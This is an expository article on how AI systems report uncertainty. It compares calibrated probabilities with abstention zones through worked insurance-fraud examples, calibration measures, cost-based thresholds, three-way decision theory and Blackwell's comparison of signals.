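# Should advanced AI systems output explicit abstention zones instead of calibrated probabilities?

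## Two ways for a system to report uncertainty

AI systems that classify documents, predict outcomes or answer questions make mistakes, and the people who rely on them need some sign of which outputs to doubt. Commonly, a system either attaches a probability to each output or commits to an answer in some cases and leaves the others open, without giving probabilities. The choice matters most to the *overseer*, the person who must act on the output, check it or overrule it.

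A system that screens insurance claims for fraud might report that a claim is "80% likely to be fraudulent". It might instead report "possible", because its designers have reserved "fraudulent" for claims above 90%, "not fraudulent" for claims below 10%, and "possible" for everything between. Both reports can come from the same calculation. An overseer who gets the number still has to decide whether 80% is enough to stop a payment. If the system reports the label instead, its designers have already decided that 80% is not enough and that somebody should look at the claim again.

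The everyday meaning of "possible" does not convey the 10% and 90% boundaries. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, gave eleven probability expressions to 19 language models and compared the answers with a benchmark pooled from 20 studies of people. The models' answers varied most for "possible", with an average of about 51%. People's answers averaged about 37% and clustered near 0% and 50%. An overseer who saw "possible" without the boundaries would probably think the claim was much safer than it is.

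### The basic terms, on one hundred claims

A probability is *calibrated* when it matches how often the predicted outcome occurs. For example, about 80% of the claims given an 80% probability of fraud are fraudulent. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, state this condition for every value, so it must also hold for claims given 5%, 30% and so on. The invented batch below meets the condition exactly.

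| Stated probability of fraud | Claims | Fraudulent in fact | Label | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | not fraudulent | 57 |
| 30% | 10 | 3 | possible | none given |
| 80% | 10 | 8 | possible | none given |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | fraudulent | 19 |
| All | 100 | 33 | 80 answered, 20 open | 76 |

The cut-offs at 10% and 90% are *thresholds*, the probabilities at which the system switches from one label to another. The 20 claims between them make up the *abstention zone*, the set of cases that the system marks as open. The system *abstains* on each of these claims, which means it reports that it is giving no answer. An abstention that passes the claim to a named decision-maker, such as a fraud investigator, is a *deferral*.

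*Coverage* is the share of cases the system answers, 80% in this batch. *Selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct, 76 out of 80, or 95%. (*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists the same measure as "reliable accuracy".) If the system had to answer every case, it would call the 30% claims honest and the 80% claims fraudulent, and get 91 of 100 right. Lowering the upper threshold to 75% would make it answer the 80% claims but not the 30% claims, which would raise coverage to 90% and reduce selective accuracy to 93%. Neither measure reflects what happens to the twenty open claims, eleven of which are fraudulent. Somebody also has to pay the *review cost*, the cost of leaving a case open and examining it further.

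Abstention is harder to define for chatbots. Wen and colleagues define it as refusal to answer, but treat it as a matter of degree because a chatbot can partly abstain by saying it cannot answer and then offering a guess. They list three reasons for abstaining: nobody could answer the question as put, the model's confidence is too low, or an answer would conflict with human values. In *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, Ravikumar (2026) proposes scoring low-confidence abstentions separately from policy refusals, which he assigns to safety tests. The distinction also matters for abstention zones, because a chatbot that refuses to explain how to make a poison is not reporting uncertainty, and no probability could replace that refusal.

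*AgentAbstain* (2026) broadens the term "abstention" for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools as well as producing text. The term then covers refusing, asking for clarification, or withholding a critical action. Timing matters more for agents because the reason to stop may appear only partway through a task, and many of their actions are irreversible.

### Four choices inside one question

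Deciding whether a system should output abstention zones instead of probabilities involves at least four decisions: what the model computes, what the overseer sees, who sets the thresholds, and what happens to the cases the system leaves undecided.

A system can compute a numerical score but show the user a label, as OpenAI's 2023 detector for AI-written text did. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models*, the tool computed a score between 0 and 1 and converted it into one of five labels. OpenAI set the boundaries between them. A text needed a score above 0.98 to be labeled "likely AI-generated", and a score between 0.45 and 0.9 was labeled "unclear". Users had to decide for themselves what to do with an "unclear" text.

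On OpenAI's own set of difficult texts, its tool labelled half of the human writing and 34% of the AI writing "unclear". In an even mix of the two, it would therefore have labelled 42% of texts "unclear". AI-written texts would make up 40% of that group and the same share of those labelled "unlikely to be AI-generated". Even among texts labelled "likely", which had scores above 0.98, only 74% would be AI-written. OpenAI withdrew the tool after about six months over its "low rate of accuracy", as Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* reported. Because the score itself was unreliable, printing it as a percentage would have misled users at least as badly as the labels did.

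Developers who care more about one kind of error than another can build that preference into a model's training, or they can train the model for plain probabilities and apply the preference afterwards. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, shows that the two routes can lead to identical decisions once the model has finished learning. The routes differ while the model is still learning, because the preference then affects which distinctions it learns. High-risk and low-risk cases can end up with nearly the same score, and no threshold applied later can separate them. Gans proves the general result under a condition that some common ways of weighting errors may break, so it is not guaranteed to hold for every system.

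What a system shows users is separate from what it computes. Apple's design guidance for developers suggests that an app predicting travel prices might replace ranges of confidence numbers with categories such as "high chance" and "low chance". The app can still keep the numbers without showing them. A display can also have more than two settings. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) treated the model's prediction and the notice that it had deferred as two separate messages, and showed volunteers either one, both or neither.

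The vendor can fix the thresholds, as OpenAI did, or leave them to the customer. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret prediction results from image classification models*, the service returns a label with a confidence score, and the customer decides how high the score must be. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) describes a more elaborate method for robots that take spoken-style instructions from people. A language model's answers yield probabilities that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. The operator supplies a table of penalties, which might be 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, and 1 for asking a needless question. A short calculation converts the penalties into thresholds, so the operator can change the penalties without retraining anything.

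Derner also has the robot follow up on open cases by asking the person a question. The robot adds the reply to the information it already had, and then must either execute or refuse. Wen and colleagues similarly recommend that when a chatbot abstains, it should ask for more information or search for it. Other systems hand the case to a specialist or put it in a queue. Two systems with identical abstention zones can differ greatly in usefulness depending on which of these they do.

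### "Instead of" and "as well as"

Replacing calibrated probabilities with abstention zones is a stronger proposal than it may look. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare two designs for loan officers and judges who work with a predictive model. One withholds every prediction whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, while the other shows every prediction and puts a yellow flag on the uncertain ones. They find the flag easier to defend under UK equality law, partly because withholding discards information that could still help in a marginal case and partly because it sends some applicants into a separate process without AI assistance. They leave open whether the flag also leads to better decisions.

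Both designs mark an abstention zone, but only one removes the probability. Evidence that labels help overseers therefore supports adding labels. Removing the probability requires further evidence, for example that the number does harm or that people ignore the label when a number appears next to it.

A company can hide the probability from the screen but keep it in a log, where an auditor can find it. If the company instead trains the model to produce only labels, there may be no probability for the auditor to find.

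### The argument for zones

In its full form, with labels replacing numbers, the argument has five premises.

1. *Overseers use probabilities badly.* Bondi and colleagues give the difficulty of communicating probabilities as a reason to consider deferral in the first place. Gans, whose analysis otherwise favours plain probabilities, allows an exception where working out a decision from a number costs the user too much mental effort. Without this premise there is little reason to take the number away.

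2. *One set of thresholds can serve the overseers who rely on it.* Every zone has somebody's view of the errors built into it. An insurer that dreads accusing honest customers and a regulator that dreads missing a fraud ring would draw the lines in different places. Hullman and colleagues count it as a merit of calibrated probabilities that each user can apply her own error costs to them, and Wen and colleagues report that users differ in how much abstention they want. The premise requires such differences to be small, or designers to set thresholds group by group.

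3. *Developers can train models to place the zones reliably.* Ravikumar points to an obstacle in the tests by which developers rank their models. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average and an abstention earns nothing, so he proposes to score abstention as an outcome of its own. It is also unsettled whether a model that has learned to abstain on one kind of question will do so on others; the studies that Wen and colleagues reviewed contradict each other. A developer can avoid training for labels by computing them from a probability, but then the probability has to be good.

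4. *People treat an abstention as a neutral absence of advice.* Most earlier work on deferral, as Bondi and colleagues observe, assumed that a person judges a deferred case exactly as she would have judged it alone. Some researchers estimated the accuracy of a human-AI team from labels that people had produced without knowing that any AI was involved. If the news of an abstention alters people's judgement, such estimates will be off, and the error could go in either direction.

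5. *Someone is better placed to decide the open cases.* Sargeant and colleagues call this assumption frequently unwarranted: a loan officer cannot see a future default any better than the model can. The decider need not be better across the board, though. On the wildlife photographs that Bondi and colleagues used, individual volunteers were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, yet a perfect division of the images between them would have reached 99.4%, because they failed on different images. A reviewer may also simply have more to go on, such as a phone call to the claimant.

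The main counter-argument is that a label computed from a probability carries less information than the probability. The claims at 30% and 80% are both labeled "possible", so an overseer who sees only the label cannot tell them apart.

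## What a calibrated probability tells an overseer

An overseer who sees 30% on one claim and 80% on another can treat the claims differently. Whether she should do so depends on how good the probabilities are in two separate respects.

### Measuring calibration

Let p be the stated probability of fraud, and let y be 1 if the claim turns out to be fraudulent and 0 if it does not. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, write perfect calibration as

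E[y | p] = p

Here E[y | p] is the share of fraudulent claims among those given probability p. Real systems miss this mark, and the usual measure of how far they miss it is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, a tester sorts the cases into groups by stated probability, finds the gap in each group between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

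ECE = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

The *Brier score* works case by case. It is the average of (p − y)², so a lower score is better.

Comparing three forecasters on the hundred insurance claims from the previous section shows how the measures differ. The first is the calibrated model, which assigns each claim a 5%, 30%, 80% or 95% probability of fraud. The second assigns 33% to every claim, because 33 of the hundred are fraudulent. The third sorts the claims into the same four groups as the first but halves every probability, to 2.5%, 15%, 40% and 47.5%.

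Of the calibrated model's ten claims at 80%, the eight fraudulent ones each add (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the two honest ones each add 0.8² = 0.64, for a sum of 1.6. The other groups add 2.85, 2.1 and 0.95, bringing the total to 7.5. Dividing by the 100 claims gives a Brier score of 0.075. The timid model is off by 2.5 points on 60 claims, 15 points on ten, 40 points on ten and 47.5 points on twenty, which averages to an ECE of 0.165.

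| Forecaster | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 0 | 0.075 | 0.93 |
| Always 33% | 0 | 0.221 | 0.50 |
| Timid model | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.93 |

The last column measures *discrimination*, the ability to tell cases apart. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen fraudulent claim has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen honest one, counting ties as half. The forecaster that always gives 33% is useless for deciding which claim to investigate, even though it is perfectly calibrated. The timid model sorts the claims as well as the first, despite its bad calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn that a developer can push ECE toward zero by predicting the overall average every time. The Brier score does not reward this, because it is lowest when the stated probabilities match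 the true ones.

Abstention zones need both good ranking and good calibration. A designer who wants to leave the twenty most doubtful claims open relies on the model's ranking to identify them. If she instead fixes the boundaries at 10% and 90%, calibration determines how many claims fall between them. With those boundaries, the timid model would label 60 claims "not fraudulent", 40 "possible" and none "fraudulent".

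Correcting a model's confidence scores afterwards improves their calibration but usually leaves their ranking of answers about the same. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, compared confidence measures on 36 pairings of language models and question sets. One corrected measure had a lower calibration error (ECE) than another, 0.069 against 0.090, but was far worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.647 against 0.836). A developer who chose by ECE alone would have picked the measure that was worse for deciding when to abstain.

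### One number for every set of costs

The main argument for showing the number comes from decision theory, and Hullman and colleagues set it out. The overseer does not know the state of the world s (fraud or no fraud). She sees a signal v, chooses an action a, and suffers a loss L(a, s) that depends on both the action and the state. If she is rational, she picks the action with the smallest expected loss:

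Σ p(s | v) × L(a, s), summed over the possible states

The signal enters this sum only through p(s | v), the probability of each state given the signal. Once the overseer has those probabilities, nothing else in the signal could change her choice. The losses are her own, and the model's builder doesn't need to know them.

An insurance claim might have an 80% probability of being fraudulent. If the insurer considers stopping an honest payment nine times as bad as paying a fraudulent one, its expected loss is 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 if it stops the payment and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 if it pays, so it should pay. A regulator who weighs the two errors equally can correctly use the same probability to reach the opposite decision, because her expected loss is 0.2 if she stops the payment and 0.8 if she allows it. Hullman and colleagues note that the actions can include gathering more evidence at a cost, so an overseer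 with a probability can also work out her own abstention zone.

Calibration makes it safe to take a probability at face value. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) builds on an older theorem about *swap regret*, the amount a decision-maker could have gained by consistently replacing one of her actions with another. Under that theorem, predictions are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who trusts them has any swap regret, however she values the outcomes.

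A forecaster who always says 33% also passes this test, so a forecast can be safe without being useful. Hullman and colleagues measure usefulness as the reduction in expected loss compared with the best fixed action chosen without the signal. If both errors cost the same, an overseer with no signal does best to pay every claim, which results in 33 errors. The constant forecast doesn't reduce that number. The calibrated model reduces it to nine, while the three labels, which merge the 30% and 80% claims, would reduce it to 13 if she had to decide every claim at once.

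### Information that only the overseer has

Hullman and colleagues add that a calibrated probability is directly trustworthy only if the overseer has no relevant information beyond the model's. In that case, they expect full automation to give the best decisions, and an organization may be keeping a person in charge only for reasons such as liability. More often, people are there because they may have information the model lacks.

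Suppose an investigator phones 200 claimants and notes whether each sounds nervous. The model had no access to these calls. It gives higher probabilities of fraud to claims that resemble the work of organized rings, whose members have rehearsed and sound calm. The fraudulent claims with lower scores come from amateurs.

| Model's probability | Caller | Claims | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | nervous | 50 | 40 |
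| 40% | calm | 50 | 0 |
| 60% | nervous | 30 | 10 |
| 60% | calm | 70 | 50 |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 40 of the hundred claims it rates at 40% are fraudulent, as are 60 of the hundred it rates at 60%. Nervousness is a fair sign of fraud overall. If the two kinds of error are equally bad and the investigator goes by the model alone, she makes 80 errors. The best policy is to stop nervous callers at 40% and calm callers at 60%, which results in 40 errors. But this requires her to become *more* lenient toward a nervous caller when the model's probability rises, which hardly anyone would think to do. If she never lets a higher probability or a more nervous voice count in the claimant's favor, she makes at least 50 errors.

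Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) prove in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that there are infinitely many situations where the model is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true frequency, but every policy of the sensible kind still does worse than the best one.

As a remedy, Hullman and colleagues propose a combined probability that is calibrated with respect to both the person's prediction and the model's. Among cases with the same human prediction, model prediction and combined probability, the outcome should occur as often as the combined probability implies. For the phone calls, the combined probabilities would be 80%, 0%, 33% and 71%, and a cut-off at 50% would then give the best policy. But the system needs the person's prediction before it can produce the combined probability, as well as a record of past cases in which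 both the person and the model made predictions.

An experiment suggests that calibrated probabilities help people less when they fit poorly with people's own confidence, and that correcting the mismatch helps modestly. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a card game with 703 participants. Each player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed the color of a card drawn from the pile, then saw an AI's probability and could revise the guess. In three groups the AI was perfectly calibrated, but the researchers varied which cards players saw, so that the players' confidence fitted the AI's well or badly. Among players whose first guess was not the best one, those in the well-fitting groups ended on the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Recalibrating the AI to the players' confidence raised that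 rate by about two points. The recalibration comparison is cleaner because the researchers chose the cards in the same way for both groups.

Private information does not favor labels, however, because a label computed from the model's probability also leaves out the phone call. Private information also makes it harder to defend one set of thresholds for everybody. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) shows that when the model's confidence and the person's are perfectly aligned, the best policy is a threshold on the model's probability that depends on how confident the person already was. An investigator who already suspects fraud should act on a lower probability than one who does not, so even a single overseer who always weighs errors the same way needs more than one threshold.

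### Groups hidden in the average

A probability that is right on average can still be wrong for every case an overseer handles. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, examined a predictor of whether a language model's answers were correct, after calibrating it topic by topic. Among computer-security answers that the predictor rated 70–80% likely to be correct, average confidence was 76.1% and 74.7% were correct. The researchers then split these answers by whether the reasoning the model wrote beforehand had considered several plausible answers. Only 50.0% of the answers with such reasoning were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although average confidence was about 76% in both groups.

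The stricter standard of *multicalibration* requires calibration within each group on a list, and the groups may overlap. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proves that an efficient procedure can achieve this for any collection of sufficiently large groups. When Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the written reasoning, the Brier score fell by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with calibrating by topic alone. However, somebody has to think of the groups first, and Hullman and colleagues consider the data requirements impractical when there are many possible answers. Developers could easily overlook language as a grouping. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports systematic differences in calibration between English and other languages, across eight model families and more than 100 languages.

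Switching to labels would make this failure harder to see and wouldn't fix it. A system that committed to every security answer it rated above 70% would also commit to the ones that are right only about half the time.

### What a bound on the error is worth

Some miscalibration always remains, because developers have limited data. An overseer can still use the numbers if she knows how much she could lose from the remaining error. Hu and Wu define the *calibration decision loss* as the most that any decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain if the predictions were corrected. This loss is at most twice the ECE. Suppose a model's ECE is 0.03 and an overseer's best and worst outcomes differ by $1,000. She then loses at most $60 per case on average by trusting the numbers.

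The bound is often loose. In Hu and Wu's example, a forecaster says 40% on days when it rains 20% of the time and 60% on days when it rains 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, yet somebody who takes an umbrella at 50% or above loses nothing, because the errors never move a forecast across that threshold. But the timid fraud model never gives a probability as high as 50%, so an overseer who considers both kinds of error equally bad pays every claim and makes 33 errors instead of nine. That is a loss of 0.24 per claim, against a bound of 0.33.

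An average can also hide a few very confident mistakes. *BAS*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that language models with similar ECE can differ greatly in how useful their confidence is for deciding when to answer, because some make more of these mistakes.

The developer also has to estimate the error from a sample. If a perfectly calibrated model states a slightly different probability for every case, each number occurs once and the outcome is 0 or 1, so every number looks wrong. Bairaktari and colleagues prove that no measure can both protect everyone who acts on the exact probability and reliably approach zero as the sample from a calibrated model grows. They propose that the overseer round the probability and act on the rounded value. In one standard version, the number of levels grows with the cube root of the sample size, so 1,000 test cases would support roughly ten levels and 8,000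 roughly twenty. This is a reason to round a probability, but not to reduce it to three zones.

### Where a language model's probability comes from

Unlike a fraud classifier, which is designed to produce a score, a language model produces text. There are three common ways to get a probability out of it.

The first uses *token probabilities*. The model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. This suits multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter, better than open questions, where the probability of one answer is split among different wordings, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris".

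The second is agreement among samples. A developer asks the model the same question many times, groups the answers by meaning and takes the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found that this share is well calibrated for base models, which have learned only to predict text. They suggest that training should remove calibration errors that are easy to fix. For example, a model that gave its most common answer 70% of the time but was right only 60% of the time could predict its training text better by giving that answer less often. This works only if the model can predict how likely each answer is before it starts writing. Calibration broke down when models reasoned step by step before answering. It also broke down after reinforcement learning had tuned them to follow instructions, as it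 has most chatbots.

The third is to ask the model to state its confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports results from doing this with eleven models released in 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. On a test of predicting how long people live, the five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the six chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150.

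Zollo and colleagues compared all three on nine fairly small reasoning models. ECE was 0.268 for stated confidence, 0.197 for token probabilities and 0.090 for agreement, which took 100 extra answers per question. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that whether stated confidence or token probabilities do better can depend on the method of measurement, even for identical answers. An overseer who sees "80%" therefore needs to know which kind of number it is and how well that kind has performed. Developers rarely publish this information. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

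## How costs turn a probability into three zones

An overseer who trusts a probability must still choose between acting on the case and leaving it open for review. The best threshold for switching between the two depends on what errors cost her and what a review costs.

### Chow's rule

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) gave the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to classify. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) states the rule for any number of possible answers. A correct answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and an abstention costs c. If the most probable answer has probability m, giving it has an expected cost of 1 − m, so the system should answer when m is above 1 − c and abstain otherwise.

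When there are only two answers, the rule produces two thresholds. The system calls a claim fraudulent if the probability of fraud is above 1 − c and honest if it is below c. The 10% and 90% boundaries used earlier correspond to c = 0.1. They suit an insurer that considers both errors equally bad and a review one-tenth as costly as an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) points out that abstention must cost more than a correct answer and less than a mistake, and that if it costs too much, the system does better to answer every time. With two answers the limit is 0.5, because the more likely answer is wrong at most half the time.

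Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the share of cases the system declines at each threshold. In the batch of a hundred claims, answering the ten on which the system is 80% confident should add two errors, and answering the ten at 70% confidence should add three. A developer can estimate these errors without knowing which claims were fraudulent, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

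### Separate costs for separate errors

Stopping an honest payment rarely costs the same as paying a fraudulent claim. Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, developed a theory of *three-way decisions* that gives each error its own cost. The three actions are to accept, reject or defer. For an insurance claim, accepting means treating it as fraudulent and stopping the payment, and rejecting means dismissing the suspicion and paying. (Chow used "reject" for abstention. Here it always means deciding that the answer is no.)

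Liu, Yao and Li (2011), in *Three-way Investment Decisions with Decision-theoretic Rough Sets*, derive the thresholds by comparing the actions in pairs. In the simplest case, correct decisions are free, a false acceptance costs A, a false rejection costs R, and a review costs c and always finds the truth. If p is the probability of fraud, the expected costs are:

- accept: (1 − p) × A
- reject: p × R
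- defer: c

Accepting is cheaper than deferring when (1 − p) × A < c, which means p > 1 − c/A. Rejecting is cheaper than deferring when p < c/R. There is a middle zone only if the second threshold is below the first, and this condition simplifies to

c < (A × R) ÷ (A + R)

The right-hand side is the expected cost of deciding without review on the most doubtful claim, where accepting and rejecting are equally bad. Unless a review costs less than this, it is not worthwhile for any claim. If both errors cost 1, the limit is 0.5, as in Chow's rule.

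Suppose an insurer puts the cost of a false acceptance (wrongly stopping a payment) at 10, a false rejection (wrongly paying) at 4 and a review at 1. It should stop payments above a probability of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, pay below 1/4 = 0.25 and review everything between. If a review cost 3, it would exceed the limit of 40/14, or about 2.86, and there would be no review zone. The insurer should then stop every claim above about 0.71 and pay the rest. Each threshold depends on the review cost and the cost of only one type of error. Doubling the cost of a false acceptance to 20 would move the upper threshold to 0.95 and leave the lower one at 0.25.

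Reviewers make mistakes, so the cost of deferring should include the cost of those mistakes. Derner proves a version of this for his robots, showing that asking a question is best only if its cost, plus the expected cost of the decision that follows, is less than the expected cost of acting immediately. Suppose the cautious insurer's investigator clears one in five fraudulent claims and wrongly stops one in twenty honest ones. A review then costs 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 on a fraudulent claim and 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 on an honest one. The review zone shrinks from 25–90% to about 41–83%, so claims with a 30% chance of fraud are no longer worth reviewing.

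A single pair of thresholds is enough only when there are two possible states. Derner's robots distinguish four kinds of instruction, and under his penalties a robot should execute an instruction only if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

An instruction that is 90% likely to be clear passes this test if the other 10% is the chance that it is ambiguous, but the robot should ask if the other 10% is the chance that it is unsafe. A label based only on the 90% would be the same in both cases.

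The zones also depend on how finely the probability varies. Derner tried estimating it from ten sampled answers, which were often unanimous. The formula that converts votes into probabilities reserves a little probability for each kind of instruction that got no votes. After a unanimous vote for "clear", the robot acts only if that reserve is below 1/28, or about 3.6%, for each of the other three kinds. In two of the six model set-ups he tested, the reserve was too large, so the robot never executed a clear instruction. On a test with smart-home instructions, the average cost in these two set-ups was 0.49 per instruction. Adding graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk reduced it to 0.13 and 0.09.

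### "Certain" and "possible" in rough-set theory

Yao's three zones come from *rough-set theory*, a way of describing a category when the available information cannot separate all its members from non-members. For example, if an insurer records only the size of a claim and the age of the policy, it can't tell apart two claims that match on both, so it has to treat them as one group.

Liu and colleagues describe the two sets in Pawlak's original model. The *lower approximation* of fraud contains the claims that are certainly fraudulent, because every claim in their group is fraudulent. The *upper approximation* contains those that are possibly fraudulent, because at least one claim in their group is. The *boundary* contains the claims that are possibly but not certainly fraudulent, and every claim outside the upper approximation is certainly honest.

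This standard is too strict for most practical uses. If the four probabilities in the hundred-claim batch came from four such groups, every group would contain both honest and fraudulent claims, so all hundred claims would be boundary cases. Pawlak's model is equivalent to Yao's with thresholds of 1 and 0. Under the cost formulas, those thresholds are right only if reviews are free or errors are infinitely expensive. Yao lowers the upper threshold and raises the lower one to admit some error. Yao's *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)* describes the thresholds as levels of tolerance for incorrect acceptance and incorrect rejection.

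He also changed what the regions mean. *Three-Way Decision*, from 2009, classifies rules by the action they lead to (accept, investigate further or reject) instead of by whether they are certain. "Certain" and "possible" describe the evidence, so two insurers with the same records must agree on them. The insurers can disagree about "accept" and "defer" without either being wrong, because those labels also reflect costs. An overseer who reads "open" as a description of the claim may conclude that the evidence is evenly balanced, when the cautious insurer's system would give that label to a claim with an 89% probability of fraud.

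### Are three options better than two?

Yao makes a strong claim in the title of a 2011 paper, *The Superiority of Three-Way Decisions in Probabilistic Rough Set Models*. One argument for it concerns total cost, and the other concerns control over errors.

A third option can't raise an ideal decision-maker's expected cost, because she can ignore it. Her expected cost falls if reviews are cheap enough to create a middle zone and some cases lie inside it. Without reviews, the cautious insurer would pay the ten claims with a 30% probability of fraud, at an expected cost of 1.2 each, and stop the ten with an 80% probability, at an expected cost of 2 each. Reviewing all twenty costs 1 per claim, which saves 12 in total. The saving per claim peaks at 1.86, when the probability of fraud is 71%.

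Deng and Yao (2014) find that a single threshold is inadequate for controlling the levels of different errors. If an insurer stops payment on every claim whose probability of fraud is above a threshold t and pays the rest, a stopped claim can have up to a 1 − t chance of being honest, and a paid one up to a t chance of being fraudulent. These limits add up to 100%, so tightening one loosens the other. With two thresholds, the cautious insurer can hold them at 10% and 25%, but it decides fewer claims immediately.

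Both arguments hold under the theory's assumptions, but they compare having the option to defer with not having it. An overseer who sees the probability can also defer. Yao's result therefore supports letting her send a case for review, but it gives no reason to hide the probability from her.

The saving also depends on using the right costs. A tough insurer might put the cost of a false acceptance at only 3, because its customers seldom leave over a stopped payment, but otherwise have the same costs as the cautious insurer. It should accept when the probability is above 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. For a claim at 80%, the two insurers' expected costs are as follows:

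| Action on a claim at 80% | Cautious insurer | Tough insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Accept (stop the payment) | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Defer (review) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reject (pay) | 3.2 | 3.2 |

The cautious insurer should review the claim, while the tough one should stop the payment. If the tough insurer follows the cautious one's label, it loses 0.4 on each such claim. The reverse mistake costs the cautious insurer 1. Over the whole batch, including the cost of errors on the claims that both insurers decide immediately, the totals are:

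| Basis for the decisions | Cautious insurer | Tough insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, no reviews allowed | 54 | 33 |
| Cautious insurer's labels | 42 | 35 |
| Tough insurer's labels | 52 | 31 |
| Probability, reviews allowed | 42 | 31 |

The tough insurer does worse with the cautious insurer's three labels (35) than it would by using the probability to decide every claim immediately (33). Three options are better than two when the overseer's own costs set the boundaries, but they can be worse when someone else's costs do.

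### When one set of thresholds can serve everyone

The second premise of the argument for zones was that one set of thresholds can serve every overseer who relies on it. In theory, two overseers with different costs can share thresholds without loss if no cases fall between the points where each would switch labels. If the batch had no claims at 80%, the cautious and tough insurers would want the same labels. The number of claims with probabilities between 67% and 90% therefore matters more than how much the insurers disagree about costs.

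When overseers share one set of thresholds, an unnecessary review wastes at most the cost of the review, which is 1 in the example, but skipping a needed review can lose more. The cautious insurer would lose about 2.3 by stopping payment on a claim just above 67%. A designer who must choose one set of thresholds for everyone can limit the worst loss by adopting the most cautious threshold on each side. This produces the widest zone and the most reviews, so it works only if reviews are cheap and there are enough reviewers.

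Even a single organization may need several sets of thresholds. Liu and colleagues calculated thresholds for eight types of oilfield, using different revenues and costs for each. For one type, a company should invest if the probability of oil is above 40% and drop the project if it is below 17%. For another, the thresholds are 65% and 62%. At a 50% probability of oil, the company should therefore invest in the first type and drop the second. A single abstention zone would not fit both types, because the first type's upper threshold is below the second type's lower one.

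If the scale were cut into four labels at 25%, 67% and 90%, both insurers could choose the right action for every claim. But each further overseer with different costs can add two more cut-offs, and a scale with enough cut-offs gives nearly as much detail as a probability.

### What a label can lose

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls one signal more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a decision-maker can achieve with the first any expected losses achievable with the second. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) gives the modern form of Blackwell's theorem, which states that every ideal decision-maker does at least as well with one signal as with another if and only if the second is a *garbling* of the first. A garbling of a signal is a new signal made from it by a fixed rule, which may add random noise but may not use any other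 information about the truth.

A label computed from a probability is a garbling of that probability, so it can't help an ideal overseer more than the probability does, whatever her costs. If she sees the probability, she can work out the label and do whatever she would have done with the label alone, and she may find something better to do.

The other half of the theorem is directly relevant to premise 2. If a label merges two different calibrated probabilities, nobody can recover the probability from the label, so for some set of costs the label is strictly worse than the probability. The tough insurer has such costs. Even if it knows that 11 of the 20 open claims are fraudulent, it can do no better than review all 20, and its total stays at 35.

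Sets of labels with different cutoffs often can't be ranked overall. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that Blackwell's standard is demanding and leaves many signals incomparable. The cautious insurer and the tough insurer each do better with their own labels, so neither set is more informative in Blackwell's sense, though the probability is at least as informative as either.

A label can be as useful as the probability, though, for a single overseer whose own fixed costs set the thresholds and who only has to choose between accepting, rejecting and deferring. In an example from Charoenphakdee and colleagues, abstaining has a cost of 0.2, so the answer is the same for any probability above 80%, whether it is 88% or 96%.

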